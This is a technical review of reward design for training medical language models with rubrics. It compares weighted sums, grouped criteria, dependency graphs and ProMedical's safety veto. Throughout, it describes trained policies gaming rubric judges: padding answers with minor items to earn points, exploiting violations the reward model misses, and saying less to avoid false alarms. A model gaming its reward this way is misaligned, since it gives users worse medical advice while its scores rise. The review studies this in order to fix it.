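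Only the strongest KL penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness. The researchers say this happened because the policy had almost stopped learning, which is roughly right, since it kept less than a third of the gain in coverage.

GPT-5.6-luna, a model from a third family, ranked eleven trained and untrained models in nearly the same order as the evaluating judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which rules out a quirk of that judge. The training judge may still have contributed, because all the rubric-based runs took their rewards from the same small model, Doubao-mini. A stricter training judge might have given less credit for merely naming things.

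The researchers also fine-tuned the model on answers released with RubricHub, each of which had the highest rubric score among six candidates. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, well above the untrained model. The questions and rubrics can therefore lead to better answers when developers use the score to choose among a few existing ones. Problems start when developers train a policy to maximize the score over hundreds of steps.

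### Groups that must hold together

The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, called ProRubric, borrows from clinical protocols, in which good work in one step cannot compensate for another step left undone. Before training, a language model sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of care, such as ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. Each group's weight is the total weight of its criteria, and an answer earns it only by meeting all of them:

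reward = sum of the weights of fully met groups / total weight

The language model then rewrites each group as a short description ending with a failure clause, which names something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. The judge reads each description and gives one verdict for the group.

The seven criteria for the feverish baby might form three groups: urgency (the referral and the ambulance signs, 2.0), home care (fluids and night checks, 0.6) and background (vaccination, causes and the parent's worry, 0.9). The short answer completes only the urgency group and still scores 2.0 / 3.5 = 0.57. The long answer now gets nothing for urgency, even though it names the ambulance signs, and scores 1.5 / 3.5 = 0.43. If the home-care group has a failure clause for advice that would keep a high-risk baby at home, the long answer drops to 0.9 / 3.5 = 0.26.

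Grouping also changes what the policy gains from improving on one criterion. If the criteria hold independently of each other, then

extra reward per unit increase in pᵢ = (group weight / W) × product of the other criteria's probabilities in the group

Suppose the policy already names the ambulance signs 80% of the time. The rate for the referral is then (2.0 / 3.5) × 0.8 = 0.46, up from 0.29 under the sum. For listing causes of fever, if the other two background items each hold half the time, the rate is (0.9 / 3.5) × 0.25 = 0.06, down from 0.09. But the rule does not account for which criterion matters most. If the policy named the ambulance signs only 10% of the time, the rate for the referral would be just 0.06, much lower than the 0.29 under the sum. Whoever forms the groups should therefore avoid putting a vital step in the same group as a difficult detail.

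One of the paper's examples has this weakness. A patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and an answer that sends them straight to hospital would get no points from the group of criteria for recognising the emergency if it left out advice not to eat or drink. The weights are also odd, because the group on possible causes is worth 118 of the 233 points and the emergency group only 59. An answer could miss the emergency and still earn 75% of the reward.

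Even so, the grouped rewards worked better than the sum. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording removed the gain from naming an item (+7.3 to −0.3). With ProRubric's failure clauses, adding a needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points. The table gives the results of training Qwen3-4B on each reward.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
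|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Grouped, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Whole-list score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

ProRubric scored 10.8 points higher on appropriateness than the weighted sum, without losing coverage. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was about half as long as the weighted sum's and met both physicians' criteria. On MedQA, a test of medical exam questions, the model's score went from 65.2 to 65.1 with ProRubric and to 62.6 with the weighted sum.

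The whole-list score did just as well without grouping or rewriting. On Qwen3-8B it scored slightly higher for appropriateness, at 47.6 against ProRubric's 45.8. Giving partial credit for each group also worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit (36.3), so the researchers do not claim that strict grouping is the better rule. In all the successful versions, no criterion earns points by itself. A developer who wants the simplest fix could start with the whole-list score, but a single rating from 1 to 10 doesn't show which criterion an answer failed, while ProRubric at least shows which phase went wrong.

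### Still below the untrained model

Training with each of these rewards made the model's answers less appropriate. ProRubric recovered 38% of the appropriateness lost with the summed reward, but still scored 17 points below the untrained model. The judges that saw no rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric had improved on the untrained model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers in about two-thirds of the pairs with a clear winner, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%.

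The researchers explain that ProRubric still adds up the groups' scores, so a policy can gain by writing more for each group. The trained model's answers are three times as long as the untrained model's, and adding material makes an answer more likely to fail a check for redundancy. The researchers call this a trade-off, since the untrained model's cautious answers miss most of the rubrics' criteria.

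However, adding up groups cannot be the full explanation. The single-group version and the whole-list score don't add up groups, yet both ended at about the same level with answers just as long. A likelier reason is that the rubrics had no criterion for brevity, so no way of combining their criteria would reliably penalise padding.

A KL penalty seems more useful here than it was with the sum. With a penalty of 0.01, ProRubric scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage. With 0.04, it scored 53.6 and 28.4, a small gain in coverage over the baseline with almost no loss of appropriateness. Developers who cannot accept any loss of appropriateness would probably choose a penalty close to 0.04.

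### Missing criteria or bad arithmetic

Mahmoud and colleagues also found that rubric training could make answers worse, and they attributed this to rubrics that omit important mistakes. *RubricArmor* (2026) follows the same reasoning and repairs defects in the rubric before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the problem to summing the criterion scores. Its experiments are better suited to establishing a cause because they changed how the scores were combined but kept the criteria the same.

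The cleanest evidence is the run that grouped the criteria without rewording them, which raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9. ProRubric is less direct evidence because its failure clauses are effectively new criteria. The whole-list score is also imperfect evidence because a judge who rates the answer as a whole can apply standards that aren't on the list. The judge took off 4.5 points for a needless test, even though no criterion prohibited one.

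But the same paper also contains good evidence for the opposing view. The researchers added to every rubric a criterion that the answer should address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking.

| Reward | Appropriateness without it | Appropriateness with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| Whole-list score | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Adding one criterion, which carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight, helped the sum almost as much as regrouping all the others. The researchers leave it out of ProRubric because it closely resembles what the physicians' criteria test. The training judge applied it crudely, marking 54% of the untrained model's answers as failing. In a checked sample, about half of the failures were undeserved. The judge detected padding much more reliably than a missing key sentence.

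The gains from the two remedies mostly add together. The criterion alone gained 8.2 points, ProRubric alone gained 10.8, and the two together gained 17.1. This suggests that they fix largely separate faults, so developers who fix only one should expect much of the problem to remain. Even the best combination was 10 points below the untrained model.

The balance may differ elsewhere. In science, where rubrics require, for example, a derivation instead of a mention, grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric's rewritten groups. The researchers did not train on physician-written rubrics, which might also give different results from RubricHub's, particularly if they penalise more mistakes.

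### Prerequisites between criteria

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, keep the weighted sum but reduce the credit for a criterion when something it depends on is missing. A language model reads each rubric in advance and draws a graph of these dependencies. During training, the judge gives each criterion a score p between 0 and 1, and the method, called GEAR, adjusts it:

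adjusted score = p × [q + (1 − q) × λ]

Here q is the adjusted score of the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit the dependent criterion keeps if the prerequisite fails. λ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the dependent criterion doesn't apply without the prerequisite. A criterion with several prerequisites gets one such factor for each.

For the feverish baby, home-care advice might depend strongly on the referral. The long answer has no referral, so q = 0, and fluids and night checks earn 0.06 each instead of 0.3. Its total is 2.02 / 3.5 = 0.577, still just ahead of the short answer's 0.571. If all five optional items depended on the referral, the long answer's score would fall to 1.3 / 3.5 = 0.37. Which answer scores higher depends on which dependencies the language model finds. Two people checked 180 of these dependencies and found 91.7% valid, but they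 could not tell from this check how many the model had missed.

| Reward | HealthBench, Qwen2.5-7B | HealthBench, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 56.7 | 54.1 |
| Hard gating (no credit if a prerequisite fails) | 54.6 | 53.0 |
| GEAR | 62.9 | 62.5 |

These scores are averages of three runs on a 500-question version of HealthBench. The Qwen model scored 55.8 with a random graph, so the gain came from the actual dependencies between criteria. GEAR also gave 96.5% less credit to criteria whose prerequisites were not met.

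Hard gating did worse than the plain sum. Lv and colleagues think this is because it throws away valid credit when the judge makes a mistake. If a judge correctly marks each met criterion as met 90% of the time and its errors are independent, an answer that meets five linked criteria passes all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). ProRubric's judge gives a single verdict on the whole group, so its errors may not multiply in this way, which could explain why ProRubric still succeeded.

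Lv and colleagues also tried writing the dependencies into the criteria, for example by adding "provided that the answer refers the baby" to the advice about fluids, and then using the ordinary sum. Across medicine, writing and law, this raised the average score from 66.5 to 70.2, while GEAR raised it to 73.3. The rewording thus achieved a little over half of GEAR's improvement, which again suggests that both the criteria and the arithmetic matter. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that the graph cannot supply missing criteria.

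GEAR's medical results are coverage scores. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the plain sum also raised coverage, but appropriateness fell sharply. It would be worth testing GEAR on the held-out consensus criteria before relying on it.

### One dimension at a time

Another approach is to train on one kind of criterion at a time instead of combining them. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained on HealthBench's five axes in turn, so the reward in each stage came from a single axis, such as accuracy or completeness. They used 4,000 questions for training and 1,000 for testing, with five runs per model.

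| Model | Weighted sum | Alternating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 |

The gains are small but appear at every size. Lan and colleagues attribute them to variance. Averaging several axes smooths out the differences between answers. The reward's variance within a group was 0.10 for the full sum and 0.16 to 0.20 for single axes. However, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so shrinking all the differences equally would not change the advantages. Wider differences would help only if they were larger relative to the judge's noise, and the variance figures don't show whether they were.

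The order of the axes also affected the results. Fixed orders averaged 0.712 on the 4B model. Trying each axis on 30% of the data before every stage, then continuing with the most successful one, raised this to 0.746 and increased training time by about 30%.

These scores again measure coverage, on questions from the same source as the training set. Alternating between axes also still leaves the criteria within each axis combined as a weighted sum. A stage that rewards only completeness encourages padded answers, and only a test of appropriateness would show whether later stages correct this.

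### Other uses of a rubric's structure

*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) groups criteria from many questions into shared capabilities, such as explaining a mechanism or weighing evidence. At each step, the method finds the policy's weakest capability for a question, gives that capability more weight in the reward, and prompts the policy to practise it if good examples are rare. The method scored 2.55 points higher than an ordinary rubric reward on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions, but only 0.08 points higher on held-out science questions from RubricHub.

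The method's parts seem to depend on each other. On 128 development questions, the full version scored 55.4 and the ordinary rubric reward scored 54.3, but removing either the prompting or the extra influence from the full version lowered its score to about 48. Huang and colleagues tested the method only on science. A medical version might treat recognising an emergency as one capability across thousands of questions, so developers could see that a policy was failing at it even while its total reward rose.

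*Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes a much smaller change. It keeps the weighted sum but randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so the model never has a fixed list to exploit. This may discourage the model from learning the quirks of particular criteria. It would do less to prevent padding, because minor advice still earns points under the remaining criteria, and some steps would leave out the criterion that rewards the referral.

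## Giving safety a veto

Grouping criteria makes it harder for minor advice to compensate for a missed referral, but an answer can still fail a whole group and earn most of the reward. A safety veto is stricter because one safety violation outweighs everything the answer does well. ProMedical, which Geng and colleagues released in April 2026, uses a veto both to label its training data and to reward the policy. The rule suits a clinical protocol, but the reward formula is less absolute than the word "veto" suggests. ProMedical's main reported gains also appear to measure how well a model judges other answers, rather than how safely it answers.

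### Fifty thousand questions

Geng and colleagues started with 823,703 samples from nine public datasets, including exam questions, patients' messages to doctors and questions about research abstracts. They removed near-duplicates, had DeepSeek-R1 rate the difficulty of each question from 0 to 10, and kept those between 5 and 9, which left 51,990 questions. Leading language models then wrote new answers, because the original replies were often short and gave little reasoning.

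The difficulty filter may have removed some of the questions where a veto matters most. DeepSeek-R1 rated questions on the breadth of knowledge they required, their technical terms and their use of numbers. "My baby has a fever" has almost none of these, so it could easily score below 5, even though a wrong answer could be fatal.

Physicians wrote short criteria, and a language model expanded them into full definitions, each with a threshold for meeting the criterion and examples of answers that pass and fail. GPT-4.1 then applied the criteria to answers, and physicians corrected its mistakes and rewrote the criteria that caused them.

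In one case, a user wrote "If you are a doctor, please answer" and asked what to expect after an 83-year-old aunt's diagnosis of liver cancer. The answer began with a disclaimer that it came from an AI, not a doctor. Under the model-written rubric, this was a violation because the answer broke the role the user had requested. A physician objected that such a disclaimer is a safety requirement. The revised rubric rewards a professional tone but counts impersonating a doctor, rather than giving the disclaimer, as the violation.

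Physicians cannot have examined every training example this closely. The ten licensed physicians who checked the test set took half an hour per pair. At that pace, reviewing each of the 51,990 questions once would take about 26,000 hours. Geng and colleagues say the experts audited and refined an automated pipeline for the training data, so the rubrics can fairly be called "physician-derived" but not "physician-written".

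Geng and colleagues also sorted GPT-4.1's mistakes before correction. About 64% were false positives, which they define as flagging an acceptable answer as a violation, and 34% were missed violations. These are shares of the mistakes, so they do not show how often GPT-4.1 was wrong. The paper concludes that the judge was too lenient on safety, but a judge whose mistakes are mostly false positives is too strict. Either the definition or the conclusion must be wrong, and a developer would need to know which, because leniency and strictness in a judge push a trained policy in opposite directions.

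### Three scores and an order

Each answer gets three scores. Proficiency (S1) is a weighted sum over the main criteria, such as accuracy and completeness. Most weights are between 0.02 and 0.05. Excellence (S2) adds bonus credit for qualities such as empathy or advice adapted to the user's situation. The safety score (S3) counts violations, so a higher number is worse.

To label a pair of answers, ProMedical applies the scores in order:

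1. If one answer has a violation and the other has none, the safe answer wins.
2. Otherwise, the answer with the higher S1 + S2 wins.

One pair of answers concerned a pregnant woman's screening results, which showed a low risk of chromosomal disorders. She had lost an earlier pregnancy to a structural defect that this test cannot detect. One answer explained the difference and recommended a detailed scan at 18 to 20 weeks. The other was warmer but claimed "15+ years of reviewing such reports". It lost because of this invented experience, regardless of its other merits.

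This is still a preference label, but now it has a recorded reason. The order also solves the problem faced by the annotators, who could rank a dangerous answer last but couldn't show how much worse it was.

However, the veto covers only what the rubric lists as a violation, and the judge's instructions define a violation as an error that the answer has committed. An answer that never tells the parent of a feverish two-month-old to have the baby seen therefore only loses points for proficiency, although nothing else in the answer should make up for leaving out NICE's two-hour limit. The veto applies to this omission only if someone writes it as a violation, for example "gives home-care advice as the whole plan for a baby under three months with a fever".

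The published examples suggest that this gap matters. Geng and colleagues show three answers that deserved a veto. Two contained invented clinical experience, and the third included the claim that blood tests "confirm the diagnosis" of pancreatitis. In another example, a medical student reported suicidal thoughts. The criterion on crisis hotlines was part of the proficiency score, with a weight of 0.15, so omitting the hotlines would have lowered the score but not triggered the veto. The judge also deducted credit for not naming KIRAN, an Indian national helpline, although the answer included its name and number.

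### One criterion at a time

ProMedical's reward model sees a criterion along with the question and the answer, which Geng and colleagues call explicit criteria injection. They trained it on pairs of answers labelled separately for each criterion, so the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(A preferred to B on criterion c) = sigmoid(r(A, c) − r(B, c))

The same two answers can now have opposite labels on different criteria. For the feverish baby, the long, sympathetic answer can win on one criterion because it acknowledges the parent's worry and lose on another because it doesn't put the referral first. The model no longer has to infer which quality decided the comparison.

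A veto also needs a yes-or-no verdict, but Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. Geng and colleagues set thresholds on the scores to get verdicts in testing. A threshold that works for one question may be wrong for another, so developers should check the thresholds on new questions, especially for kinds of violation that were rare in training.

The finished model found 86.8% of the violations in the test set, and 91.5% of the answers it flagged really had one. GPT-5 found 73.9%, and 79.2% of its flags were correct. However, either these figures or the safety accuracies in the main results may be mislabeled. For six of the ten models tested, the F1 score calculated from these figures matches the safety accuracy to within 0.03 points. The two measures agree only if a model correctly clears as many answers as it correctly flags, which is unlikely to be true of six models.

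### The reward on the feverish baby

During GRPO, the three scores become one reward:

reward = clip(S1 + α × S2, 0, 1 + β) − λ × S3

The clip function keeps the first part between 0 and 1 + β. Here α sets the value of bonus qualities, β is how far they can raise an answer's score above the ordinary maximum of 1, and λ is the penalty for each violation.

Suppose, using invented scores and settings, that α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, so an answer can earn at most 1.2 before penalties. The parent of the feverish baby gets three answers. The short answer starts with the two-hour instruction and names the signs that call for an ambulance. The thorough answer covers every criterion kindly and clearly, but adds that the baby doesn't need to be seen if paracetamol brings the fever down. The empty answer only recommends consulting a healthcare professional.

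| Answer | S1 | S2 | S3 | Reward, λ = 0.2 | Reward, λ = 1.2 | Reward, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and safe | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Thorough, with a dangerous error | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Empty caution | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

If the penalty λ is small, the dangerous answer scores higher than the empty one. At λ = 1 + β, the two tie. Every safe answer scores higher than every unsafe one only when λ is larger than 1 + β, because a safe answer then earns at least 0 and an answer with one violation earns less than 0.

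The same gap separates one violation from two, so a single number can rank all responses by safety first. Geng and colleagues contrast their method with "holistic" scalar rewards. GRPO needs a scalar reward in both cases, so the important differences are the size of λ and the clip. Without the clip's upper limit, a policy could collect enough bonus points to offset a violation.

One worked example instead gives an answer a penalty of minus infinity for any violation. This puts answers in the intended order, but GRPO cannot train on the penalty literally, because the average reward of any group containing a violating answer would also be minus infinity.

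### When the veto has no effect

Even a large λ ranks only the answers that the policy happens to write. Suppose all eight answers in a GRPO group tell the parent that a fall in temperature rules out serious illness. Two would earn 1.2 without the penalty and six would earn 0.7. With λ = 1.5, their rewards are −0.3 and −0.8. Subtracting the same amount from every reward lowers the mean by that amount and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so

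advantage = (1.2 − 0.825) / 0.217 = +1.73 for the two better-written answers

and −0.58 for the others, exactly as if there were no penalty. Training then makes the most polished dangerous answers more probable. Changing λ to 10 or 1,000 would make no difference. This is most likely to happen where the untrained model makes the same mistake every time, which is also where it most needs correcting. Developers can at least count the groups in which every answer has a violation, and add a safe answer to them or leave them out.

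If seven of the eight answers contain the error and the other offers only empty caution, the cautious answer gets the highest reward and training reinforces it. This is arguably an improvement, but the policy learns to say less instead of learning to give the two-hour instruction.

Ties cause a different problem, because the policy learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. At λ = 1.2, a group made up only of perfect unsafe answers and useless safe ones would have eight rewards of zero. *ConRub-Med* restores a training signal by comparing exactly tied answers in pairs. In its experiments, these comparisons helped mainly with generalisation, while the three-state verdicts did more for medical performance. Here, safety would have to come first in the pairwise comparison, or the more impressive unsafe answer would probably win.

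Training also rewards habits across many questions, where a veto on single answers can be outweighed. Suppose a more confident style adds 0.1 to the usefulness of every answer but causes a violation in 5% of them. With λ = 1.5, the average reward changes by

0.1 − 1.5 × 0.05 = +0.025

so the less safe style earns more, even though every individual violation is heavily penalised. A larger λ would reverse this result, but GRPO limits how much a larger penalty can achieve. Because it divides by the group's standard deviation, a single unsafe answer among eight can never have an advantage below −2.65. At λ = 100, the violation would also dominate the standard deviation so completely that safe answers scoring 0.9 and 0.3 would end up less than 0.02 apart. The policy would learn to avoid the violation but almost nothing about which safe answer is better.

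### Missed violations and false alarms

The formula treats S3 as known, but the reward model has to estimate it. If it finds 86.8% of violations, the thorough but dangerous answer has an average reward of

1.2 − 0.868 × λ

With λ = 1.3, the dangerous answer's average reward is +0.07, still above the empty answer's zero even though λ is larger than 1 + β. The penalty must exceed 1.38 for the dangerous answer to score below the empty one on average. Training could make this worse if the policy learned the kinds of violation that the reward model tends to miss, as happened with the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments.

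Raising λ makes each false alarm lower the score more. If half of the test answers had violations, the precision and recall that Geng and colleagues report would mean false alarms on about 8% of safe answers. That rate is unlikely to make an empty answer outscore a good one. The short, safe answer for the baby would still average 0.9 − 1.5 × 0.08 = 0.78.

The effect on individual sentences is more worrying, because a policy could raise its reward by dropping useful details one at a time. A typical proficiency criterion is worth about 0.03. With λ = 1.5, adding a sentence to meet it lowers the average reward if the sentence raises the chance of a false alarm by more than two percentage points (0.03 / 1.5). A judge can find more to object to in a specific statement, such as a dose or a time limit, than in "consult a healthcare professional". An empty answer might also escape the false alarm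 that a correct but blunt answer receives.

Physicians can reduce this risk by keeping the list of violations short and concrete. A judge is unlikely to misapply "says that a fall in temperature rules out serious illness", but it could mistakenly apply "gives an unauthorised diagnosis" to a correct explanation of why a baby is at high risk. Developers should also track how often the policy's answers contain the required instruction, because the violation rate could fall simply because the policy is giving less advice.

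### Where the headline gains come from

ProMedical reports in its abstract that training Qwen3-8B with GRPO, guided by the reward model, improved the policy's overall accuracy by 22.3% and its safety compliance by 21.7%. The results for judging other models' answers suggest that these gains have a different origin. In the table below, each column except the last shows the share of comparisons on individual criteria that a model got right, and "overall" shows how often it picked the winner under the safety-first order.

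| Model, acting as judge | Proficiency | Excellence | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 49.74 | 52.24 | 65.64 | 64.30 |
| GPT-5 | 92.06 | 91.94 | 77.39 | 76.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.84 | 89.09 | 80.00 | 78.55 |
| ProMedical's reward model | 90.26 | 92.06 | 87.39 | 86.55 |

The reward model started from Qwen3-8B, and its lead over that model is

86.55 − 64.30 = 22.25 points overall

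87.39 − 65.64 = 21.75 points on safety

The safety test has 230 pairs. The reward model judged 201 correctly (87.39%) and Qwen3-8B judged 151 correctly, a difference of 50 pairs, or 21.7% of the test. Both headline figures therefore match the reward model's improvement as a judge, and the policy is unlikely to have improved by the same two amounts.

The gains, which are in percentage points, thus appear to measure safety recognition, meaning how often a model spots a violation in someone else's answer, rather than how safely the policy itself behaves. The claim and its supporting figures are unchanged in the version published in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

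The improvement in judging is still substantial. The reward model got 201 of 230 safety judgments right, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 82.5% to 91.1% for its accuracy. GPT-5's interval is 71.6% to 82.3%, so the smaller model's lead on this test is probably not due to chance. A version trained from Llama-3-8B reached 86.10% on safety, so the result does not depend on Qwen.

However, the reward model had a considerable advantage because its training data and the test questions came from the same curated collection, with the same kind of criteria, while GPT-5 had only its instructions. The untrained Qwen3-8B was also easy to beat, since it performed close to chance on proficiency and excellence. 230 pairs cannot cover many kinds of violation. If 20 of them concerned missed emergencies, the reward model could get half of those wrong and still have the same total.

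### What the ablations show

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a method to see how much it contributed. Geng and colleagues report these results for the reward model.

| Version | Pairwise accuracy | Proficiency | Excellence | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 88.50 | 90.85 | 92.80 | 90.26 |
| Without explicit criteria | 83.15 | 84.62 | 86.10 | 81.33 |
| Without safety data | 84.30 | 89.80 | 91.50 | 79.20 |
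| Without excellence data | 87.12 | 90.50 | 85.40 | 89.95 |
| Soft penalty instead of a veto | 86.95 | 91.10 | 93.05 | 82.65 |
| Without the bonus margin (β) | 87.45 | 90.95 | 86.50 | 90.15 |

At face value, naming the criterion added 8.9 points to safety and the veto added 7.6. Removing the safety data lowered safety the most but barely changed proficiency, which supports the idea that a model does not learn to recognise violations just by learning what a competent answer contains. Replacing the veto with a soft penalty slightly raised both proficiency and excellence, so the veto seems to have slightly reduced both.

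The full model's safety score of 90.26 in the ablation is doubtful. In the main results, 90.26 is its pairwise accuracy on proficiency, and its safety score for single answers is 88.50. Both numbers appear in the ablation's first row, apparently with their labels swapped. The score of 90.26 also cannot be a share of the 230 safety pairs, since 207 correct gives 90.00 and 208 gives 90.43. If the full model's safety score is really 88.50 and the other rows are right, explicit criteria added 7.2 points and the veto added 5.9. Both effects would be smaller than reported but in the same direction.

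It is also unclear what the soft-penalty row tested. If a reward model scores each criterion separately, changing how the scores are later combined should not affect how well it scores a safety criterion, unless the change also altered its training labels. Geng and colleagues attribute the drop to the policy writing very long answers to make up for the safety penalty. A policy could plausibly respond this way, since ten extra criteria worth 0.03 each would cancel a penalty of 0.3. But the table is supposed to show how well a reward model scores answers, not how a policy writes them.

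The results for the trained policies make this harder to resolve.

| Policy training | Safety | Proficiency | Excellence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.10 | 86.40 | 88.20 | 72.05 |
| PPO | 87.40 | 88.10 | 89.50 | 74.20 |
| GRPO, all scores in one weighted sum | 81.50 | 91.20 | 89.10 | 73.15 |
| GRPO, ProMedical's reward | 90.26 | 90.85 | 92.80 | 76.39 |

ProMedical's policy and reward model have the same proficiency, excellence and safety scores to two decimal places. The policy was scored on writing answers and the reward model on comparing them, so at least one set of scores is almost certainly wrong. The July 2026 version contains the same duplicates. The "overall" score must also have a different meaning for each model, because it is within a point of the safety score for the reward model but almost 14 points below it for the policy. Until someone rescores both models, neither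 the policy's safety score of 90.26 nor its 8.8-point safety gain over the weighted sum is reliable evidence that the veto made its answers safer.

### The trained policy

The choice of reward affected safety more than the choice of algorithm did, if the policy results are roughly right. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an older reinforcement learning method that trains a second network to predict rewards, whereas GRPO uses the group's average reward. With ProMedical's safety-first signal, DPO and PPO both scored higher on safety than GRPO did with a weighted sum, although their overall scores were within about a point of GRPO's.

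The comparison with DPO does not isolate the effect of the algorithm. DPO learned from fixed pairs in the preference dataset, while GRPO trained on answers that the policy wrote to a separate set of 10,000 questions. Geng and colleagues attribute DPO's lower scores to its lack of exploration, but the difference in questions may also have contributed. GRPO took about 450 hours of GPU time, compared with 100 for training the reward model.

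A separate chart compares Qwen3-8B policies trained with different reward signals. On HealthBench, ProMedical's policy scored 53.64 and ORBIT's scored 47.41. The policies trained with UltraMedical, an existing collection of medical preference data, and with Gunjal and colleagues' method both scored 46.27. On ProMedical's own benchmark, its policy scored 76.39 and the next best scored 71.8. The 6.2-point lead on HealthBench is better evidence because HealthBench's criteria came from outside the project. But the chart omits the untrained Qwen3-8B, so it cannot be used to confirm a 22-point gain, and a total HealthBench score mostly measures coverage.

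The KL penalty may also have affected these results. Geng and colleagues set it at 0.04, the strongest value in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which kept the policy close to the untrained model. The two projects used different rewards, so the same value may not have the same effect. A run with a weaker penalty would help show whether the veto or the KL penalty was restraining the policy.

Another experiment used the reward model, trained mostly on English criteria, to train a policy for Chinese medical tasks. The policy beat a supervised fine-tuning baseline on all seven tasks from MedBench, a Chinese benchmark, with reported gains of 5.0% to 28.9%, the largest on psychiatric questions. This suggests that the criteria carry over between languages, but the baseline had no reinforcement learning, so some of the gain may have come from the extra training rather than the veto.

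### Small gains on UltraMedical

Geng and colleagues also relabelled UltraMedical's preference data with rubrics from three projects and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each version. They compared training on the question alone, with the full criteria added, and with each dimension handled separately.

| Source of the rubrics | By dimension | With criteria | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original UltraMedical) | – | – | 80.53 |
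| Gunjal and colleagues | 81.32 | 80.10 | 79.03 |
| ORBIT | 81.63 | 81.07 | 80.85 |
| ProMedical | 83.60 | 82.32 | 81.94 |
| ProMedical, with retrieved medical sources | 84.28 | 83.20 | 81.60 |

ProMedical's rubrics raised the score by 1.4 points without any change in the model's input, and by 3.1 points when the model handled each dimension separately. Retrieving guidelines and research papers while writing the rubrics added another 0.7 points. The other projects' rubrics also worked better when the dimensions were handled separately, so separating the scores seems to help even without ProMedical's criteria.

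These gains are much smaller than the 22 points on ProMedical's own benchmark, partly because the starting score was already above 80. The baseline is also imprecise, since the same 80.53 appears in the results for Llama-3-8B and so cannot be a separate baseline for each starting model. ProMedical's rubrics also averaged about 3,900 tokens per question, compared with roughly 750 for each of the other two projects. The safety rules alone took about 760 tokens.

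## Choosing a training method and rewarding each clinical step

In ProMedical's results, safety depended more on the choice of reward than on the choice between DPO, PPO and GRPO. Developers can also use simpler methods, either training the model to imitate good answers or leaving it unchanged and having it revise each answer against criteria. With any of these methods, a single score for the whole answer cannot show which step of a protocol went wrong, so several groups have started to reward steps separately.

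### Imitating good answers

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers word by word. This takes less computation than reinforcement learning because no judge has to score answers during training. Developers use the criteria beforehand to write or select the examples.

In ClinAlign's pilot study, GPT-5.1 wrote three answers to each of 3,000 HealthBench questions, using the rubric, a model-written draft and a clinician's ideal answer. Lyu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on all 9,000 answers for two passes. Its score on the training questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, mostly during the first pass. On the 2,000 held-out questions, the score fluctuated with no lasting gain. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the model memorised the rubrics without learning to generalise, but any memorisation was incomplete, since the model still missed nearly half the points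 on the training questions.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the opposite. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate RubricHub's answers, each the highest-scoring of six under its rubric, raised the model's appropriateness from 54.1 to 66.3. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern.

| Qwen3-8B | Appropriateness | HealthBench coverage | MedQA | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 62.5 | 31.4 | 69.0 | 42.9 |
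| Imitation | 75.6 | 40.4 | 67.8 | 31.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, weighted sum | 29.5 | 36.4 | 68.9 | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, ProRubric | 45.8 | 39.9 | 69.9 | 50.0 |

The two studies' different measures do not explain their disagreement, because imitation also raised coverage here, on HealthBench questions outside the training data. The number of questions is a likelier reason. RubricHub's answers seem to cover about 26,000 different questions, compared with 3,000 in the pilot, and Lyu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked better with more questions, even with the same amount of compute.

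How the examples were made may also matter. A model that is given the rubric will include details the question alone would not suggest. If the rubric for a feverish baby gives a point for mentioning urine tests, all three example answers will probably mention them, and the model being trained has no way to learn why. Picking the best of six finished answers puts less pressure on each one to satisfy every criterion. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so this explanation is tentative.

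Outside its main task, imitation lowered the 8B model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, by 12 points and the 4B model's score on MedQA by 5.7 points. The science comparison with reinforcement learning is uneven, though, because the study used one imitation model for all four subjects but trained a separate model for science with reinforcement learning.

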